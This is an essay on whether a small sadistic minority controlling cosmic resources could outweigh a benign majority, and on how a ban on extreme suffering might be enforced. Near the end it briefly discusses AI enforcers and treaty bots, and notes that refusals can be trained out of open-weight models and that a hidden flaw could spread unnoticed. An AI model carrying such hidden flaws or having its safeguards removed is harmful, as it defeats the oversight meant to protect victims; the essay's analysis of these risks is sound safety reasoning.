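A cruel share well below the break-even point can still be a catastrophe. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that our civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a 1% cruel share would be 200 million. Moving a unit of resources from cruel to benign use improves the total by g + k, the good gained plus the harm avoided, whether or not the total is positive.

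### Whether pain is cheaper to produce than pleasure

If computers can run minds that feel, someone who wanted as much suffering as possible would probably design minds to suffer rather than use human victims, and could run a great many of them on the energy of a single star. Carl Shulman considered this possibility in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). He used "hedonium" for computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for the equivalent for pain. H is the pleasure that hedonium produces per joule, and D is the pain that dolorium produces per joule.

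Shulman expects by default that H equals D. A mind may need certain connections to be aware of a feeling, remember it and act on it, but it would need them for pleasure and pain alike. If he is right, and both sides made the most of their resources, g would equal k and the break-even share would be 50%. A future with somewhat more hedonium than dolorium would then be good on balance, and even quite weak benevolence might produce one.

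Ordinary experience suggests that pain is stronger than pleasure. Most people would refuse an hour of the worst torture even if an hour of the greatest pleasure came with it. Shulman attributes this to evolution. A deadly injury prevents an animal from having any more offspring, while one sexual encounter adds only a few, so animals evolved to feel some injuries more strongly than any pleasure.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), list further evolutionary reasons, which they credit to Shulman, for differences between pain and pleasure. Animals escape from pain quickly and prolong pleasure, so pain has to be more intense for them to learn as much in less time. Pleasure also has to fade, because an animal that never tired of eating would neglect everything else. People designing artificial minds would not have to copy these features.

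In the comments on Shulman's post, the writer Gwern objected that a body can be broken in far more ways than it can be healthy, and that pain is easy to cause by stimulating a nerve, while pleasure is hard to cause on demand. Shulman replied that evolution created the link between damage and pain, so artificial minds need not have it. Gwern answered that if a mind's satisfaction depended on accurate information about the world, satisfying it would require putting the world in good order.

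That last point seems important for people who want real friends and real achievements, because pleasant illusions would not satisfy them. A torturer can use illusions, because pain based on an illusion hurts just as much. So H might equal D for simple feelings, while the things many people value still take more resources to produce than suffering does.

Magnus Vinding's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, challenges Shulman's starting point by asking why anyone should assume symmetry. Vinding notes that most of us have felt neither the greatest pleasure nor the worst pain. He adds that intense suffering has been a useful motivator for evolved animals and might remain useful in a highly competitive future. If so, this would affect g more than k, because many of those suffering would be workers in the majority's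 own economy.

Another problem is what to count as a unit of pleasure or pain. Knutsson (2017) compares Shulman's question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody could answer without knowing what counts as one unit of each. One proposal is to count the smallest differences in feeling that a person can notice, but it is unclear how to apply this to a fish, let alone to a computer designed to produce as many such differences as possible. Ole Martin Moen argues instead, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. If Moen is right, pleasures and pains can in principle be added together, but we would still need a way to measure them.

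Knutsson also distinguishes efficiency from intensity. Hedonium might consist of a vast number of mild pleasures, if those gave the largest total. H could therefore equal D even if the worst pain were much more intense than the best pleasure. The comparison leaves out the resources needed to invent and build the hardware, which might be lower for pain.

H = D is a reasonable guess about simple feelings in designed minds, but very little evidence supports it. The evolutionary argument is a good reason not to assume that the gap between human pain and human pleasure would carry over to other minds, but it doesn't show that the gap would disappear.

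### How much good the majority would do

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that most futures that sound wonderful would achieve only a small part of what was possible. They measure value on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1. A future has a value of 0.1, for example, if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

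One example is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live at any one time. All of them are free and very happy, war has ended, and animals hardly suffer. Many readers would be delighted with this future, but if value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, a society that stays near one star misses nearly all the possible value. Even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of it.

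This matters for the break-even share because g is an average over everything the majority owns, including what it leaves unused. Suppose the majority owned 99.9% of all galaxies but used only one in a thousand of them, for excellent purposes. Its g would be 0.001. A sadist who filled the remaining 0.1% with the worst possible suffering would cancel out all the good the majority had done.

Galaxies that people do use could also do far less good than they could have. Forethought expects the best uses of resources to do much more good per unit than typical ones, partly because the best experiences seem much better than ordinary ones. In one survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy he found in love. MacAskill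 and Moorhouse doubt that he would have, but take the remark as a sign of how much experiences can vary.

A single mistake could also spoil an otherwise excellent future. People might create billions of digital servants and ignore their interests, or fill the galaxies with blissful minds when friendship and knowledge were what mattered. Forethought illustrates this by treating a future's value as the product of several scores between 0 and 1. The scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

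If there are five such scores, all independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their expected product is 1/32, or about 0.03. Half of all futures have a product below 0.01. If k is 1, the break-even share is 3% when g is 0.03 and about 1% when g is 0.01. This is only a toy model, and its results depend heavily on how many factors it includes.

The comparison is unfair if it assumes that only the majority wastes its resources. A typical sadist might fall as far short of the worst possible use of a galaxy as a typical kind person does of the best. If g and k were both 0.01, the break-even share would be 50% again. So a low g makes a small cruel share more dangerous only if great harm is easier to achieve than great good.

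There is some reason to think that a small cruel share of resources could outweigh a benign majority's. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compared a world containing only intense, mindless pleasure with a world containing only intense physical pain. He thought the pleasant world might be good, but surely not very good, while the painful one was very bad. If a good future needs many things to go right together, and a terrible one needs only pain, people who aim at harm have the easier task. But hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, will disagree about the pleasant world, because they think a very good future needs only pleasure.

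The majority might also do better than these examples suggest, because some of its members will try to find out what is best and pursue it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that MacAskill once thought a surviving civilisation would achieve less than 1% of the value it could, but now estimates 5–10%. If k is 1, values of g in that range give break-even shares of about 5% to 9%. The estimate is only a rough stand-in for g, because it covers the whole future and so already allows for some of the harm that cruel people might do.

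Well-meaning people could also make g negative. *No Easy Eutopia* suggests that the suffering of farmed animals may cancel out most or all of the improvement in human lives over recent centuries. If the majority did something similar on a larger scale, the total could be negative even if no one were cruel.

### What cruel people would do with their share

Setting k to 1 means assuming that cruel people want as much suffering as possible and pursue it efficiently. Most sadists would probably want something else. They might prefer a few victims whose faces they could see and whose pleas they could hear, rather than a warehouse of computers in unbearable pain.

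Such victims would use resources very inefficiently. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that the human brain uses only about 20% of the body's energy, that conscious experience accounts for part of this, and that the most intense experiences account for a still smaller part. They think minds designed for extreme feelings could be orders of magnitude more efficient. If human-like victims suffered a thousandth as much per unit of energy as dolorium would, then k would be 0.001. Even with a g of just 0.01, benign people would then do more good than cruel people did harm, unless cruel people owned more than about 91% of all resources.

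The desire for cruelty may also be satisfied before resources run out, as the experiments on spite suggest. Suppose one person in a thousand is a sadist who torments one victim at a time for ten hours a day. In a population of 8 billion, 8 million sadists would cause 80 million hours of torment a day, while everyone else would have about 128 billion waking hours. An hour of torment would have to be about 1,600 times as bad as an ordinary waking hour is good for the total harm to equal the total good.

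Some people would consider it that bad. The figure would also be lower if each sadist tormented many victims at once. But it would not grow with the number of galaxies each sadist owned, and every extra good life the majority created would raise it.

These limits don't apply to someone who wants suffering that nobody watches, or to a fanatic who wants all unbelievers to suffer. Even so, such a person might not try to maximise suffering. A retributivist, for example, might insist that the victims be the actual wrongdoers, which would rule out designed minds. The people who could bring k close to 1 have an unbounded desire for suffering, don't need to see it, and don't care who suffers. They are therefore a small part of an already small group.

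A blackmailer might also try to maximise suffering, because the worst threat may extract the most. One commenter on Shulman's post noted that such threats are most likely to succeed where powerful groups care about happiness. The futures with the most hedonium might therefore also contain the most dolorium.

### Published guesses about the balance

Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that future people will spend 40 times as many resources on aims we would endorse after careful reflection as on aims directly opposed to them. They expect most other resources to go to aims we would consider neutral. Their main reason is that the range of possible values is enormous, so people whose values drift from ours are much more likely to want something irrelevant to us than the exact opposite of what we want. They also think that most human wishes about others are kind, and that laws tend to keep cruelty below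 the level a cruel minority would choose.

If benevolent aims receive 40 times the resources that cruel aims do, the cruel share is 1/41, or about 2.4%, of the resources spent on both. The harm then outweighs the good only if each unit spent on cruelty does more than 40 times as much harm as a unit spent on kindness does good.

They also consider how the future looks to somebody who cares only about reducing suffering. They assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains things that matter morally, and that kind people would then spend a quarter of their resources on relieving suffering that already exists. The expected share of resources going to relief is:

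0.20 × 0.25 × 0.975 ≈ 4.9%

This is about twice the 2.5% that would go to creating suffering. However, a critic who prioritises reducing suffering thinks the ratio of kind to cruel spending should be at most 10 to 1. Relief would then receive 4.5% and cruelty 10%, which reverses the conclusion. The critic argues that the beings who spread furthest will probably favour having more life, and may increase suffering even when they are trying to help.

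Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their inputs wild guesses, and the critic's ratio has no better basis. The disagreement shows that a fourfold change in one guess can determine the answer for someone who cares only about suffering. For someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally and thinks they take the same resources to produce, the future is clearly good under either ratio.

Another of their calculations, which includes no cruel people, shows how uncertain g is. They extrapolated from today's humans, farmed animals and wild animals to a civilisation that spread all of them through space. The total was positive when they weighted each creature by its neuron count, because happy humans then dominated, but negative when they used the square root of that count, which gives more weight to small wild animals.

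*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, another reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, suggests that human extinction may be the lesser evil, given how bad the future could be. It mentions retributivism among the things that could affect the future's value. But it was written for an exercise in criticism by people who had already committed to one side, so its conclusion is weaker evidence than its individual arguments.

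### How moral theories weigh a small cruel share

Classical utilitarians add up everyone's happiness and subtract everyone's suffering. In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick set out this view and described a neutral state, the "hedonistic zero", with pleasures above it and pains below. On this view, the break-even formula needs no changes, and a cruel share of 1% outweighs the rest only if k is more than 99 times g.

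Other people give suffering more weight than an equal amount of happiness. If they multiply it by w, the break-even share becomes:

m = g/(g + w·k)

With g and k both at 1, the break-even share is about 9% if w is 10, and 1% if w is 99. Hurka, for one, thinks that pain is a greater evil than equally intense pleasure is a good. Two people may disagree about the break-even share because one expects pain to take fewer resources to produce, which means a higher k, or because one thinks pain matters more, which means a higher w. It is important to keep k and w separate, because raising both for the same reason would count that reason twice.

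Some philosophers go further and deny that happiness has any value beyond the absence of suffering. Epicurus held that complete freedom from pain is the highest pleasure, and Schopenhauer had a similar view. Sidgwick thought this contradicted common experience. If Epicurus was right, adding happy people to an empty galaxy does no good, so g is zero and any cruel share makes the total negative.

Lexical views allow that happiness is good but hold that no amount of it can outweigh extreme suffering. The political philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld has discussed a view of this kind, and Vinding defends one. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom the Center for Reducing Suffering quotes, says he can't see how happiness could compete with suffering for moral priority, even when the experiences are of similar intensity.

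On a lexical view the break-even share is zero, but the total might be negative even without a cruel minority. Among trillions of people, a few would probably suffer terribly through accident or disease, however kind everybody was. The cruel minority would then matter because of how much extreme suffering it added. With even 0.1% of all galaxies, it could cause far more than all accidents combined.

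One of the best arguments for such views comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. If we add up happiness and subtract suffering, a world where vast numbers of people live in pure agony can be better than a smaller world where everyone is extremely happy, as long as the first world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Arrhenius called this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The first world closely resembles a future with a galaxy of torture and a majority whose lives are mediocre but numerous enough to outweigh it.

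The main argument against lexical views is that they need a sharp boundary. A year of agony seems less bad than a million years of slightly milder agony. We can repeat this comparison, with a little less pain and a lot more time at each step, until the pain is only a mild headache. Someone who thinks agony is worse than any number of headaches must say that at one step, a tiny reduction in pain matters more than any amount of extra time. Defenders of lexical views can accept this boundary, but it is hard to say where it lies.

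Someone who is unsure which view is right could average them. Giving equal credence to a w of 1 and a w of 10, and assuming both views value happiness equally, yields an average w of 5.5. With g and k at 1, the break-even share is then about 15%. *Moral Uncertainty*, a 2020 book by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, notes that relieving suffering matters more than promoting happiness on some reasonable views and matters less on none. Uncertainty should therefore push classical utilitarians towards giving suffering at least a little extra weight. However, the result depends on how one compares the views, and Forethought found that different methods can favour opposite choices.

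### When value has an upper limit

Some people think that value can't keep growing forever, so the billionth happy galaxy adds much less than the first. Hurka explored such a view in 1983, and Derek Parfit discussed one on which the value of happiness has an upper limit but the badness of suffering has none.

If the limit applies to the whole universe, it hardly affects the break-even share. Forethought points out that the universe is probably enormous and may contain many other civilisations. Anything people from Earth do would then change a very large total only slightly, and over small changes a curve is nearly a straight line.

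If the limit applies only to the difference that our own civilisation makes, the result depends on how one adds up goods and bads. Suppose x good star systems have a value of:

f(x) = x/(1 + x)

Suppose that one good star system has a value of 0.5 and that the total value of any number of them can't exceed 1. Suppose also that there are 10²² star systems, roughly Forethought's figure for the affectable universe, and that a bad system does as much harm as a good one does good. One can either subtract the number of bad systems from the number of good ones and then apply the formula, or apply the formula to each number separately and then subtract the results.

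| How one adds up | Value if one star system is bad | Value if 1% of them are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract first, then apply the limit | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| Separate totals, with equal limits | 0.5 | Almost 0 |
| Separate totals, with badness counting double | 0 | Almost −1 |
| Separate totals, with no limit on badness | 0.5 | About −5 × 10¹⁹ |

In the last row, each bad system subtracts 0.5. The facts are the same in every row, but a cruel share of 1% is either almost irrelevant or an overwhelming disaster, depending on the row. With separate totals and badness counting double, one bad star system in 10²² is enough to cancel out the rest.

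MacAskill and Moorhouse find it more natural to total good and bad separately, and a combined total does have a strange consequence. If a million galaxies of horror exactly balanced some number of good galaxies, the combined total would be zero, and adding one very happy star system would raise the value of the whole future to 0.5, half the maximum. But separate totals have odd consequences too. If there is also a limit to how much badness can count, adding an enormous amount of suffering to a universe that already contained a great deal would hardly matter. If there is no such limit, even a small chance of a very bad future could make extinction look preferable.

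These results are least reassuring for people with ordinary moral intuitions. Many people feel that a few galaxies of happy people would be nearly as good as a billion such galaxies, and that twice as much torture is twice as bad. Anyone who holds both views should worry about even a very small cruel share, because creating more happy people soon adds too little value to make up for the torture.

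### Rights and the refusal to add up

Many philosophers reject such sums altogether. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more satisfaction from resources than anyone else that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. As Barabo puts it, an altruistic doctrine then seems to justify pure selfishness in the monster and self-destruction in everyone else.

The example is especially troubling if the monster is a sadist. Classical utilitarians count a sadist's pleasure as good in itself, so k is the victims' suffering minus the sadist's enjoyment. With human beings, the suffering is nearly always greater. But a sadist who could redesign his own mind might enjoy each act of torture more than the victim suffered from it. His k would then be negative, and classical utilitarians would have to conclude that his cruelty made the future better. Vinding complains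 that people who treat happiness and suffering symmetrically rarely address this implication, and often just reply that such cases are unrealistic. That reply is weaker here because the technology under discussion could create such cases.

Nozick thought people have rights that nobody may violate for the sake of a larger total. Someone who agrees will see no point in looking for a break-even share. Torturing an unwilling victim is wrong even if every other galaxy is full of happy people, because their happiness doesn't compensate the victim.

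A person who believes in rights can still care about numbers, since torturing a million people violates more rights than torturing one. On this view, a sadist with 0.1% of all galaxies could commit by far the greatest wrong in history, even if a classical utilitarian would judge the future a great success overall.

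## Protecting sentient beings inside distant or sovereign holdings

A cruel owner with a thousandth of all galaxies could potentially commit the worst wrong in history, so it matters whether anyone outside could stop him. Althaus and co-authors suggest that humanity might adopt a kind of constitution for every galaxy. They think its most important rule would plausibly be a ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. They see this as a natural extension of human rights law, but leave open how anyone would enforce it across intergalactic distances.

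The ban would need a clear definition of who it protects, a way to find out what owners are doing, enough power to stop them, and people willing to use it. Existing laws against cruelty meet some of these needs, but rarely all of them in one place.

### Who the law protects

The closest thing to such a ban today is the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984), which more than 170 states have joined. Members may not use war or any other emergency to justify torture. But its definition of torture leaves out pain that comes only from "lawful sanctions", and covers only severe pain that someone intentionally inflicts on "a person", for purposes such as punishment or interrogation, with a public official taking part or consenting.

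A private sadist who tortured people for pleasure would therefore fall outside the convention. This gap hardly matters on Earth, where ordinary criminal law covers him, but the owner of a remote star system might be the only legal authority there. A fanatical government could also make endless pain the penalty for leaving its religion and call that a lawful sanction. Many lawyers would reply that a sanction must also be lawful under international law. They are probably right, but that would help the victims only if someone could enforce international law against that government.

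Laws against animal cruelty protect animals even from their owners and on private land. In 1829, New York made it a crime to cruelly beat or torture a horse, ox or sheep, even one's own. In England and Wales, inspectors can enter land where they reasonably believe an animal is suffering and can take the animal away, though they need a warrant to enter a home. These laws are a good precedent for protecting victims whom the law treats as property.

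Animal protection laws have large exceptions. Most American states exempt customary farming practices, so a pet dog has far more protection than a chicken on a factory farm. The laws also apply only within a country's borders. Britain banned fur farming in the early 2000s but kept importing fur from countries that allowed it.

Future victims may include digital minds. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of how they came into existence or whether they consist of neurons or computer chips. To apply this principle, a court would have to know whether a program was conscious, and scientists have no agreed test for that.

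Lawmakers can sometimes act without being certain which beings are sentient. In 2022 the British Parliament recognised octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient, after scientists had reviewed more than 300 studies. But much of that evidence concerned behaviour, such as tending a wound. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a fairly simple program could learn to protect a virtual limb and look for virtual painkillers. A law that relied on behavioural tests might therefore protect programs that feel nothing, and it might also miss minds that a cruel owner had designed to suffer without showing it.

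The word "involuntary" creates another loophole, because a torturer might design victims who agree to their own torment. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could engineer consent this way, and say we should avoid creating minds likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their creation. The charter could allow voluntary suffering, such as a monk's fast, but ignore the consent of anyone whose mind the torturer had designed.

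### Finding the victims

The UN's Committee against Torture can open a confidential inquiry when it receives reliable evidence of systematic torture, but its members can visit the country only if the government agrees. Syria joined the Convention against Torture in 2004, but its government tortured and killed thousands of prisoners at Saydnaya, near Damascus. Rebels, rather than inspectors, opened the prison in December 2024.

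More than 90 states have joined a later protocol under which they agree in advance to let UN inspectors visit any place of detention. Even this doesn't guarantee entry. When inspectors visited Australia, which had joined, in 2022, the state of New South Wales refused to let them into its prisons. The inspectors suspended the visit and later cancelled it. Australia is a wealthy democracy, and a torturer would have much more to hide.

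Satellites can photograph a prison, but Bostrom and Shulman note that somebody could create, imprison and torment digital minds invisibly inside a single computer. They conclude that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of running such minds, including privately owned computers. They suggest something like the services that protect children from abuse at home.

They also propose a way to inspect computers without exposing secrets unrelated to crime. An AI inspector would have full access to a machine, report any crime it found, and then erase its memory of everything else. Everyone could read its source code beforehand to check how it worked.

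Inspectors wouldn't have to check every computer. If an owner used a fraction f of his machines for torture, and inspectors checked n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one case would be:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one machine in a thousand held victims, 3,000 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of those machines. If one in a million did, the same chance would take about three million checks. Random inspection is therefore much better at catching an owner who devotes a large part of a galaxy to cruelty than one who devotes a tiny part. It also works only if inspectors can recognise suffering and the owner can't hide machines or move victims before an inspection.

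Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. Homomorphic encryption, for example, already lets a computer work on data without decrypting them, so even someone with access to the machine can't read them. At present it typically makes computing thousands of times slower. With a thousandfold slowdown, a sadist could run only a thousandth as many victims at the same speed, but one who owned a whole galaxy might accept that. Inspectors could respond by banning large encrypted computations, but this would seriously reduce everyone's privacy.

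### Trying torturers in foreign courts

Under the United Nations Convention against Torture, a member state that finds a suspected torturer on its territory must either extradite the suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Many countries go further with universal jurisdiction, which lets their courts try certain crimes regardless of where they took place or the suspect's nationality. REDRESS's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026) covers 91 cases based on this and similar powers in 20 countries, with 23 convictions in 2025.

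These courts have convicted some powerful people. Hissène Habré, who ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, fled to Senegal after losing power. In 2016 a special court there sentenced him to life in prison for torture and other crimes. But Habré had been out of power for 25 years, and his victims had spent much of that time campaigning for a trial.

Leaders still in office are much safer from prosecution. In November 2023, French judges ordered the arrest of Bashar al-Assad, then the president of Syria, for complicity in war crimes and crimes against humanity. An appeal court upheld the warrant the following June, and a prosecutor appealed again (Lemos, 2025, *The French Court of Cassation Endorses Head of State Absolute Personal Immunity*). The ruling by the Cour de cassation (2025), France's highest court for such cases, includes the argument that a leader's immunity comes from the equality of sovereign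 states.

France's top court annulled the arrest warrant for former Syrian president Bashar al-Assad in July 2025. According to JURIST's *France court overturns arrest warrant against former Syria president Bashar Al-Assad*, the court rejected the argument that fundamental rules of international law, from which no state may depart, override a sitting leader's immunity. FIDH, a federation of human rights groups, reports that the court also gave no weight to France's refusal to recognise Assad as Syria's legitimate leader. The Associated Press' *Top French court upholds some of Assad’s legal protections* (2025) explains that France could still issue new warrants, since Assad was no longer in office. But by then he was living in Russia, which had given him asylum.

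The International Criminal Court doesn't recognise this immunity, but it has no police. In 2023 its judges issued a warrant for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. The following year he visited Mongolia, a member of the court, and Mongolia didn't arrest him.

Foreign courts can punish torturers who travel or lose power, and the threat may deter others. But the courts can do very little about an owner who never has to leave his own star system and never loses control of it.

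### Using force to protect people

In 2005 the world's governments endorsed the "responsibility to protect". Under this principle, each state has a duty to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a state manifestly fails to do so, other states may act together, including by force, through the UN Security Council, where any of its five permanent members can veto the action.

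The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya in March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's army approached the rebel city of Benghazi. Air strikes by NATO countries and their partners stopped the army, but they continued for months and helped the rebels overthrow Gaddafi. Libya later fell into another civil war. Russia and China, which had abstained from the vote on Libya, complained that the intervention had gone far beyond protecting civilians. In October 2011 they vetoed a resolution condemning Syria's government, although it didn't authorise force. They might have vetoed it anyway to protect an ally, but after the intervention in Libya they had a good argument for doing so.

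A state that stops atrocities in another country may get little credit for it. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and drove the Khmer Rouge from power within weeks. It acted mainly because the Khmer Rouge had been attacking Vietnamese villages, but the invasion ended one of the worst mass killings of the century. Most other governments condemned it, and the UN let the Khmer Rouge's representatives keep Cambodia's seat for years.

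Governments have mostly used force to stop atrocities when they had another reason to fight and the other side was weak. They don't invade North Korea to free its political prisoners, because it has nuclear weapons and a powerful neighbour. The owner of a distant holding who could destroy an approaching fleet would probably be even safer from intervention.

### How distance changes rescue

No signal can travel faster than light. The table shows how long help would take to arrive if a witness immediately sent a message to Earth and rescuers left at once at 90% of the speed of light. Digital minds might run faster than human brains, so the last column gives the time a victim running 1,000 times faster would experience.

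| Victim's location | Message reaches Earth | Rescuers arrive | Time for a fast digital victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star system | 4.4 years | 9.3 years | 9,300 years |
| 1,000 light years away | 1,000 years | 2,100 years | 2.1 million years |
| Far side of the Milky Way | 75,000 years | 158,000 years | 158 million years |
| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 5.3 million years | 5.3 billion years |

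Rescuers from Earth would arrive far too late for most victims. A network of guards stationed among the stars could respond faster, but they would need instructions before they left, since asking Earth for permission would at least double the delay. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a rescue fleet could never reach the most distant settlements.

Rescuers might also lose the battle. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill considers the possibility that star systems will be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever first took a system could keep it indefinitely. On Earth such advantages have been temporary, as when castles protected weak rulers until attackers had good cannon. But if technology eventually stops advancing, attackers may never get a weapon that overcomes the defenders' advantage.

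Physics gives some support to the idea that distance favours defenders. Someone in the Milky Way who aimed a laser at Andromeda would be using an image 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take just as long to arrive, so anything that moved unpredictably would be nearly impossible to hit. An invasion fleet would have to slow down, which would probably make it visible. Defenders might only need to nudge a missile slightly off course. These advantages shrink between neighbouring stars, and planets are easy targets at any distance because their orbits are predictable.

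Protecting victims is also harder than defeating their owner, because a beam that destroyed the owner's computers would kill the minds inside them. Some people would think death better than endless torment, but the victims might disagree. An owner could also keep happy people as hostages in the same machines.

### What founders could do before settlement

People on Earth can still refuse to launch the ships before anyone leaves, but this opportunity may not last long. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. *How to make the future better* suggests delaying widespread settlement to keep options open. A delay would give people time to agree on a charter, but anyone who broke the agreement to delay could get a head start.

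**Conditions on title.** A founding authority could recognise ownership of a star system only if the owner accepted the ban. It could also bind anyone who later bought or inherited the system. An owner who broke the condition would lose the title and, with it, the right to trade with law-abiding neighbours. This could deter a collector who wanted to buy more galaxies. It would do much less to deter a sadist who already had everything he needed and could defend it, since he wouldn't care whether anyone recognised his title. A buyer secretly acting for someone else could also evade any check on applicants.

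**Inspection rights.** Inspectors could live in each system from the start, which would remove the delay in discovering abuse, but the owner might later expel, deceive or reprogram them. North Korea accepted international nuclear inspectors in the 1990s and expelled them in 2002. In 2003 it left the treaty banning it from having nuclear weapons, and in 2006 it tested its first bomb. Outsiders could treat the inspectors' silence as a warning, but by the time they noticed it, the owner might be too strong to stop.

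The first ship to a system might carry little more than an AI and some tiny robots, which would build everything else. If founders trained that AI to enforce the ban on cruelty, owners who wanted to break the ban would have to override their own infrastructure. MacAskill describes how an AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. People would store copies of the AI in many places and regularly reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. This would be like asking James Madison, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution meant.

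This may be the strongest protection, because it doesn't depend on anyone arriving later. It could fail if the owner built new computers without the restriction, or retrained the AI. People can already train the refusals out of AI models whose weights are public. A hidden flaw would be even worse, because founders might copy it to every star system before anyone noticed.

Rivals would also have to trust the enforcing AI. Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", AIs that would enforce agreements. Two powers could build one together, but this fails if either cannot detect a trap the other has hidden inside. Alternatively, the less skilled side could build the bot and the more skilled side could inspect it, but this works only if the less skilled side can build a capable enough bot.

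**A right to leave.** The charter could oblige every owner to let inhabitants go, and oblige other systems to take them in. The convention against torture already includes part of this right, since members may not send anyone back to a country where there are substantial grounds to expect torture. For digital minds, leaving could be as simple as transmitting a file to another computer, but the owner could keep a copy, and this identical victim would stay behind. The right would also do little for victims who never learn about it, or whose owner designed them not to want to leave.

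**Intervention after settlement.** If everything else failed, neighbours could threaten sanctions or war. A credible threat might deter owners who cared more about their own safety than about being cruel, and it would not require surveillance of people who had done nothing wrong. It would be weakest against fanatics willing to die and owners whose defences could withstand an attack.

The measures taken before settlement look more promising than using force later, mainly because they don't require outsiders to win a war against a prepared defender. None of them is reliable alone. If a holding had both an AI that refused to torture anyone and resident inspectors who could report tampering with the AI, the two safeguards would fail in different ways, so an owner would have to defeat both.

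### The danger of the enforcer

An authority able to look inside every computer could become the worst tyrant in history. Searching a computer that runs a digital person could mean searching that person's thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman argue that inspection may even have to reach inside the minds of powerful AIs, because such an AI could create and abuse other minds within its own. A community that had crossed the galaxy to govern itself might reasonably object to inspection, even if it had never hurt anyone. Inspectors that forget what they see would be less intrusive, but the community would still have to trust whoever built them.

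The people the authority was supposed to restrain might also capture it. Suppose that without the authority, cruel people would control 1% of all resources. The authority could reduce this to zero, but with probability p, a cruel person captures it at some point in the future and then controls everything. The expected share held by cruel people is then p, so the authority reduces that share only if p is below 1%. If cruel people would otherwise control only 0.1%, p would have to be below one in a thousand. We have little evidence that an institution could stay that secure over the whole future, since even the US Constitution, one of the oldest still in force, is less than 250 years old.

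One of the best objections to a single powerful enforcer is that a tyrant could capture it. The objection applies less to many separate guards that can each enforce only one rule and can't conquer anything, since capturing one would give a tyrant little power. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that several groups in society jointly supervise any AI police and military forces. Joint control lowers the risk of capture, but it can also cause deadlock, as it often has in the UN Security Council.

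Someone who couldn't capture the enforcer might still change the meaning of the rule. A religious fanatic could claim that blasphemy causes believers extreme suffering, or that parents who raise their children without religion are condemning them to hell. Althaus and co-authors may make this easier by suggesting that the charter also protect the moral views of others, including fanatics, for instance against gratuitous burning of holy books. It would be safer to count only pain that a victim directly feels and to leave out offence.

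Governments that aren't fanatical also bend definitions. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. The department withdrew the advice in 2004, after it leaked. A charter that nobody could amend would prevent such changes, but it would also preserve the founders' mistakes, such as leaving out a kind of mind they didn't know could suffer. One compromise would make it easy to add new kinds of victims to the definition and very hard to remove any.

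Finally, a ban could start the war it was meant to prevent. In the earlier example, an actor with linear demand and a secure 1% of all resources would attack only if its chance of winning everything was above 1%. If the ban halved the value of its share, a chance above 0.5% would be enough. Someone who wanted only other people's suffering would get nothing from peace under the ban, so any chance of victory would be reason enough to attack. Althaus and co-authors say they don't want to disempower fanatics at all costs, because such absolutism would itself risk conflict. The danger is probably smallest if everyone agrees to the ban while no cruel group is strong enough to fight it, and if those groups can keep their territory and everything else they value.

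### Why a narrow ban might win wide agreement

Most people would give up almost nothing by accepting the charter. The collector, the shrine-builder and the altruist could keep their projects, and a strict religious community could live by its own laws, as long as it didn't torture anyone. Believers who think only God may punish sinners after death have a religious reason to oppose a man-made hell.

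People who couldn't recognise digital minds as equals might still accept the ban on torturing them, because it wouldn't give those minds votes or resources. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers digital minds that might have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. Many people would resist giving such minds a vote, especially if someone could make a billion loyal copies before an election.

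Powerful people would also have a selfish reason to agree to the ban. If technology makes it possible to copy a human mind, a thief could steal a copy of a president or a billionaire and torture it, so even a ruler who cared about nobody else might want every other owner to accept the ban. Bostrom and Shulman compare the piracy of digital minds to kidnapping.

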